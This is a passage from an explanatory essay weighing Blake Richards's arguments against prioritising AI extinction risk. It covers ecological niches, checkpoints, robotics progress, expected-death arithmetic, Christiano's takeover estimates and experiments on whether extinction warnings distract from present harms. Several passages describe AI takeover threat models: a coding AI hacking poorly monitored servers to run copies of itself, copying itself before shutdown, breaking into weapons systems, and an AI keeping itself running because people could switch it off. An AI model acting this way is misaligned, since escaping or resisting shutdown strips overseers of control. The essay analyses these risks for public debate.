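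Shah argued that a coding AI might not need to manipulate anyone, because it could break into less closely monitored servers and run copies of itself there. The copies could spend time learning and planning. The AI would have to know that people would object and were watching its server, but this takes far less understanding of people than manipulating them does. Hacking is also much closer to programming than persuasion is, so a narrow coding specialist might be especially good at it.

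### What would change Richards's mind about scale

On the podcast, Richards also described what would convince him that scale, meaning larger models with more training, is enough to produce intelligence. Developers would have to make models larger without changing the architecture or the method of feeding in data. The resulting systems would have to seem intelligent all the time, with no "weird behaviors" however hard people looked for them. In 2022, even the most impressive systems showed silly behaviour after a little probing. He allowed that this behaviour might disappear in models a couple of orders of magnitude larger, and that he might then conclude that scale is all you need.

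That has not happened. Developers have changed both the architecture and the training since 2022, so progress since then does not isolate the effect of scale. Richards had bet that new architectures would bring further large improvements and that the choice of data would keep mattering. Strange mistakes have not disappeared either. In the pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. When Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to keep messages near a target length, some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to adjust the target every day.

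Failing the test is weak evidence about danger, although passing it would be strong evidence about scale. One reader of the interview replied that an AI could speed up research, or even take over the world, and still occasionally do something silly. Another suspected that people make many mistakes that would seem just as laughable if an AI made them. Some mistakes would make an AI less dangerous, for example by exposing a plan to escape human control. But an AI can behave oddly and still be very good at a dangerous task, and the models that struggled to keep to a word limit came from the same group of systems that out-argued world champion debaters.

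## The Noema essay's case against making extinction by AI a global priority

Richards thinks human extinction is very unlikely even if superintelligence arrives, for reasons that come mostly from biology and economics rather than from his theory of intelligence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by some of the field's leading experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Richards and three colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that it should not. He wrote the essay with Agüera y Arcas, the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie and the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar, the last two both at the Université de Montréal and Mila.

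The same four people published a shorter version in The Economist, "Fears about AI's Existential Risk Are Overdone". As Krohn mentioned on the Super Data Science Podcast, it appeared next to an article in which Yoshua Bengio, then Mila's scientific director, explained why he was worried.

They deny only that the risk of extinction by AI should rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which is a narrower claim than the titles suggest. They accept that a rogue AI could cause extinction, that flawed or misused AI could kill millions of people, and that some research on extinction is worthwhile. The dispute is partly about how much a "global priority" demands. Richards told an interviewer that September that he takes the term to mean something that all governments spend heavily on and all researchers have to think about. He would have supported a statement that researchers need to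 consider extinction from AI.

The essay mentions that intelligence has many forms, but it grants superintelligence for the sake of argument, so its case could succeed even if Richards is wrong that AGI is incoherent.

### How one species wipes out another

Richards and colleagues argue that intelligence does not usually decide whether one species wipes out another. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues are replying to people who worry about AI, who often point out that humans have wiped out less intelligent species.

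According to the essay, one species drives another extinct in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or habitat it needs. The authors think none of these fits current AI. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It cannot hunt people unless it controls weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build, and its emissions in 2023 were tiny compared with those of construction and transport.

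Because AI depends on people, Richards and his co-authors expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. Richards went further on the podcast in November 2023, saying that evolution favours species whose niches (the resources and conditions they live on) complement one another, and that species compete for dominance only when they share a niche. He argued that an AI that sought to survive and reproduce would therefore want to preserve humanity "above all". For this reason he finds superintelligence reassuring and is more afraid of "dumb" AI. His example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a simple device that ends the world by launching nuclear weapons automatically.

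The Devonian example shows that a species can cause a mass extinction without being intelligent, but not that superior intelligence is harmless. The plants killed animals without hostility, by changing the atmosphere as a side effect of growing, which is close to what many people fear from AI.

Byrnes raised a problem for the niche argument in 2022. He described the human niche as including living on every continent, inventing computers and walking on the moon, and asked what would happen when AI could occupy it too. An AI that could do every human job would share much of our niche, and Richards says competition happens within shared niches. Data centres already use land, water and electricity that people could use for other things.

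Richards also assumes that the AI's norm would be its own survival. His critics partly agree. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it must exist to achieve the goal. Such an AI would have good reason to protect the people who run its power stations, but it would also have a reason to stop depending on them, because they could switch it off.

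Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. People depend on chickens and keep billions of them alive, but it would be odd to say this arrangement is good for the chickens. A student who replied to the essay in 2023 argued that an AI could take control of the future and keep people only as a resource. Humanity would survive, but the catastrophe could be about as permanent as extinction. Richards considers the enslavement of humanity as unlikely as its extinction, but the ecological argument gives him less reason to rule out enslavement than extinction.

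Richards's argument about dumb AI is stronger, since a limited system could do terrible damage by mistake. But many possible AIs fall between a doomsday machine and a perfectly prudent superintelligence. An AI might be capable enough to defeat people and still fail to realise that it would need them afterwards.

The essay concedes that AI's dependence on people could end, and with it the protection that mutualism gives them. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, the authors write, a superintelligence might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them.

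### Whether people would notice in time

The authors expect full automation to take a long time. They call each major step towards it a checkpoint, at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Other checkpoints include the expansion of data centres and any decision to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They also thought in 2023 that robotics was progressing far more slowly than AI and would probably continue to, because software is easier to copy and improve than machinery.

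Robots have improved since then, but unevenly. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it can adapt to a new machine in a few hours but is still slow and clumsy at fiddly tasks. According to DeepMind's own results, which appear in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 32% at a dustpan task.

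DeepMind announced the next version in November. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robot worked in factories in Hungary and Germany, taking metal brackets from bulk bins and putting them into containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job's progress while another controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line.

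A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid but low for a factory. If it applies to each part, a set of ten parts would all be right only $0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time. The essay still seems right that a fully automated economy is a long way off, since sorting brackets is much easier than running a copper mine. But its reason for expecting robotics to lag is weaker than it was, because better AI models now make better robot controllers, and a controller that adapts to a new machine within hours gets around some of the slowness of hardware.

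The Mercedes trial is also the kind of step that the essay calls a checkpoint, and the companies involved understandably treated it as good news. No single robot trial makes humanity superfluous, and an improvement from 96% to 99% would seem even less of a reason to stop. Checkpoints are useful only if somebody has decided in advance what would be too much and has the power to prevent it.

Military AI is a harder case because the danger is easier to see, yet governments may go ahead anyway. The essay calls for doing everything possible to stop them from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. On the podcast, Richards said that AI should only ever support human decisions in war and that lethal uses should be regulated as strictly as medicines, but he doubted that such limits would hold. Krohn pointed out that in Ukraine, where jamming cuts drones off from their operators, each side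 has a strong reason to let drones fire without a human decision. Richards agreed, and said that rivalry between states would add to the pressure.

Some limits are easier to agree on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing to this, and the statement does not cover drones.

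Swoboda and colleagues are especially sceptical of checkpoints that come after superintelligence. By definition it would be better than people at hacking and persuasion, so it might break into a weapons system rather than wait for access, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone switched it off. The essay suggests handling manipulation the way companies handle phishing, by training people and building software to detect it. That would help against scammers but would be a weak defence against a system that argues better than its trainers, as some models already do.

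This reply moves a little too quickly past the essay's point about physical limits, since hacking cannot produce a chip factory that nobody has built. But an AI could take control before the economy is fully automated, have people do the physical work for pay or under threat, and automate it later. The slow process of automation would then come after the takeover, too late to serve as a warning.

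Earlier checkpoints are more promising because people would still be in charge. Swoboda and colleagues think those people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it, which is difficult when new abilities are hard to predict, and then agree not to build it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no leading lab joined.

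### The wager with finite numbers

The essay compares the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinitely bad outcome would outweigh everything else however unlikely it was, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. The essay is right to reject this way of setting priorities, but the case for worrying about AI does not depend on it. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 8 billion multiplied by the probability of extinction, which is a finite number.

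| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |

The essay uses asteroids as an example of an extinction risk that the world sensibly treats as a low priority. If an asteroid big enough to kill everyone arrives once in 100 million years, the chance in any century is about one in a million, as in the last row. A 1% risk from AI would be ten thousand times as high. Deciding how much to spend also requires estimating how much the money would reduce the risk, if at all. Cutting it from 1% to 0.9%, for example, would prevent 8 million expected deaths.

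*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Richards and colleagues could accept this and still say that extinction by AI is unlikely enough to ignore, so their conclusion depends on how likely extinction is.

Richards distrusts other people's probability estimates. In the September 2023 interview, he compared them to a poll of palaeontologists about the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur, which would produce a precise-looking number without anyone knowing the answer. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the essay's own estimate that extinction by rogue AI is "extremely unlikely".

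Paul Christiano thinks the danger is both likely and close. He heads the Alignment Research Center, pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026), and the three-year risk at close to 50% if the labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

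By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is not the same as extinction. But even if only one takeover in a hundred led to extinction, a 10% chance of takeover would mean 8 million expected deaths. Christiano's numbers are personal judgements, and Richards has a good reason not to adopt them. But they show that a well-informed person can think the risk is high without appealing to infinity. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Richards calls a mentor, also spoke at the lectures, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he was worried too.

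The essay asks why people who believe in the risk do not want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. It suggests that most AI researchers would probably reject such measures and so, at some level, think extinction is a distant prospect. But Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Others may believe in the risk but oppose a ban because they think it would fail or do more harm than good.

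### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns

The Noema essay also argues that attention is limited, since governments pass only so many laws each year and researchers cannot study everything. In the interview, Richards said that politicians remember only a few points from a meeting. He said extinction will certainly be one of them, and it may replace a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions. Laws meant to prevent extinction could also conflict with other aims. For instance, limits on the open release of models might keep dangerous AI from spreading but make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

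Byrnes had answered a similar argument from Richards in 2022. He wrote that an audience would think a lecturer was nuts for asking why anyone should worry about future sea-level rise when people are dying of heart disease now. Byrnes is right that the existence of one problem is no evidence about how serious another is, but his example understates how much competition for attention matters. Heart disease and sea level mostly concern different experts and agencies, whereas one committee may have to deal with both biased AI and rogue AI.

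The same overlap means that some work helps with both present harms and extinction risk. The student who replied to the essay gave the example of interpretability, which is research into how a model produces its answers. It could help people find the causes of false statements now and signs of dangerous plans later. The essay itself accepts that work on detecting manipulative AI would have immediate benefits.

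The interviewer asked Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar why the argument would not also apply to climate change, where cutting emissions could distract from helping people through today's heatwaves. They replied that scientists understand the harm from emissions much better than the risk from AI, and agree on the remedy. Richards compared AI to climate science in the 1970s, and said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence became as strong as the climate evidence was around 2000. That standard is sensible, but it depends on how likely extinction is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it, much more than on whether the risk distracts from other problems.

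Part of the claim about attention can be tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

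Participants then rated the risks. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
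| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group of the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

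But Richards was mainly worried about politicians, regulators and researchers. Survey participants can rate every risk higher, but a government that spends more on one problem has less for the others. A few headlines also have much less influence than years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

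Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. Warnings about extinction do not seem to have distracted from present harms in these cases, though nobody knows how much more funding those organisations would have received, or which other bills would have passed, without those warnings. A more direct test of Richards's claim would be to brief some legislators on AI's present harms alone and others on those harms plus extinction, and ask both groups a month later what they remembered.
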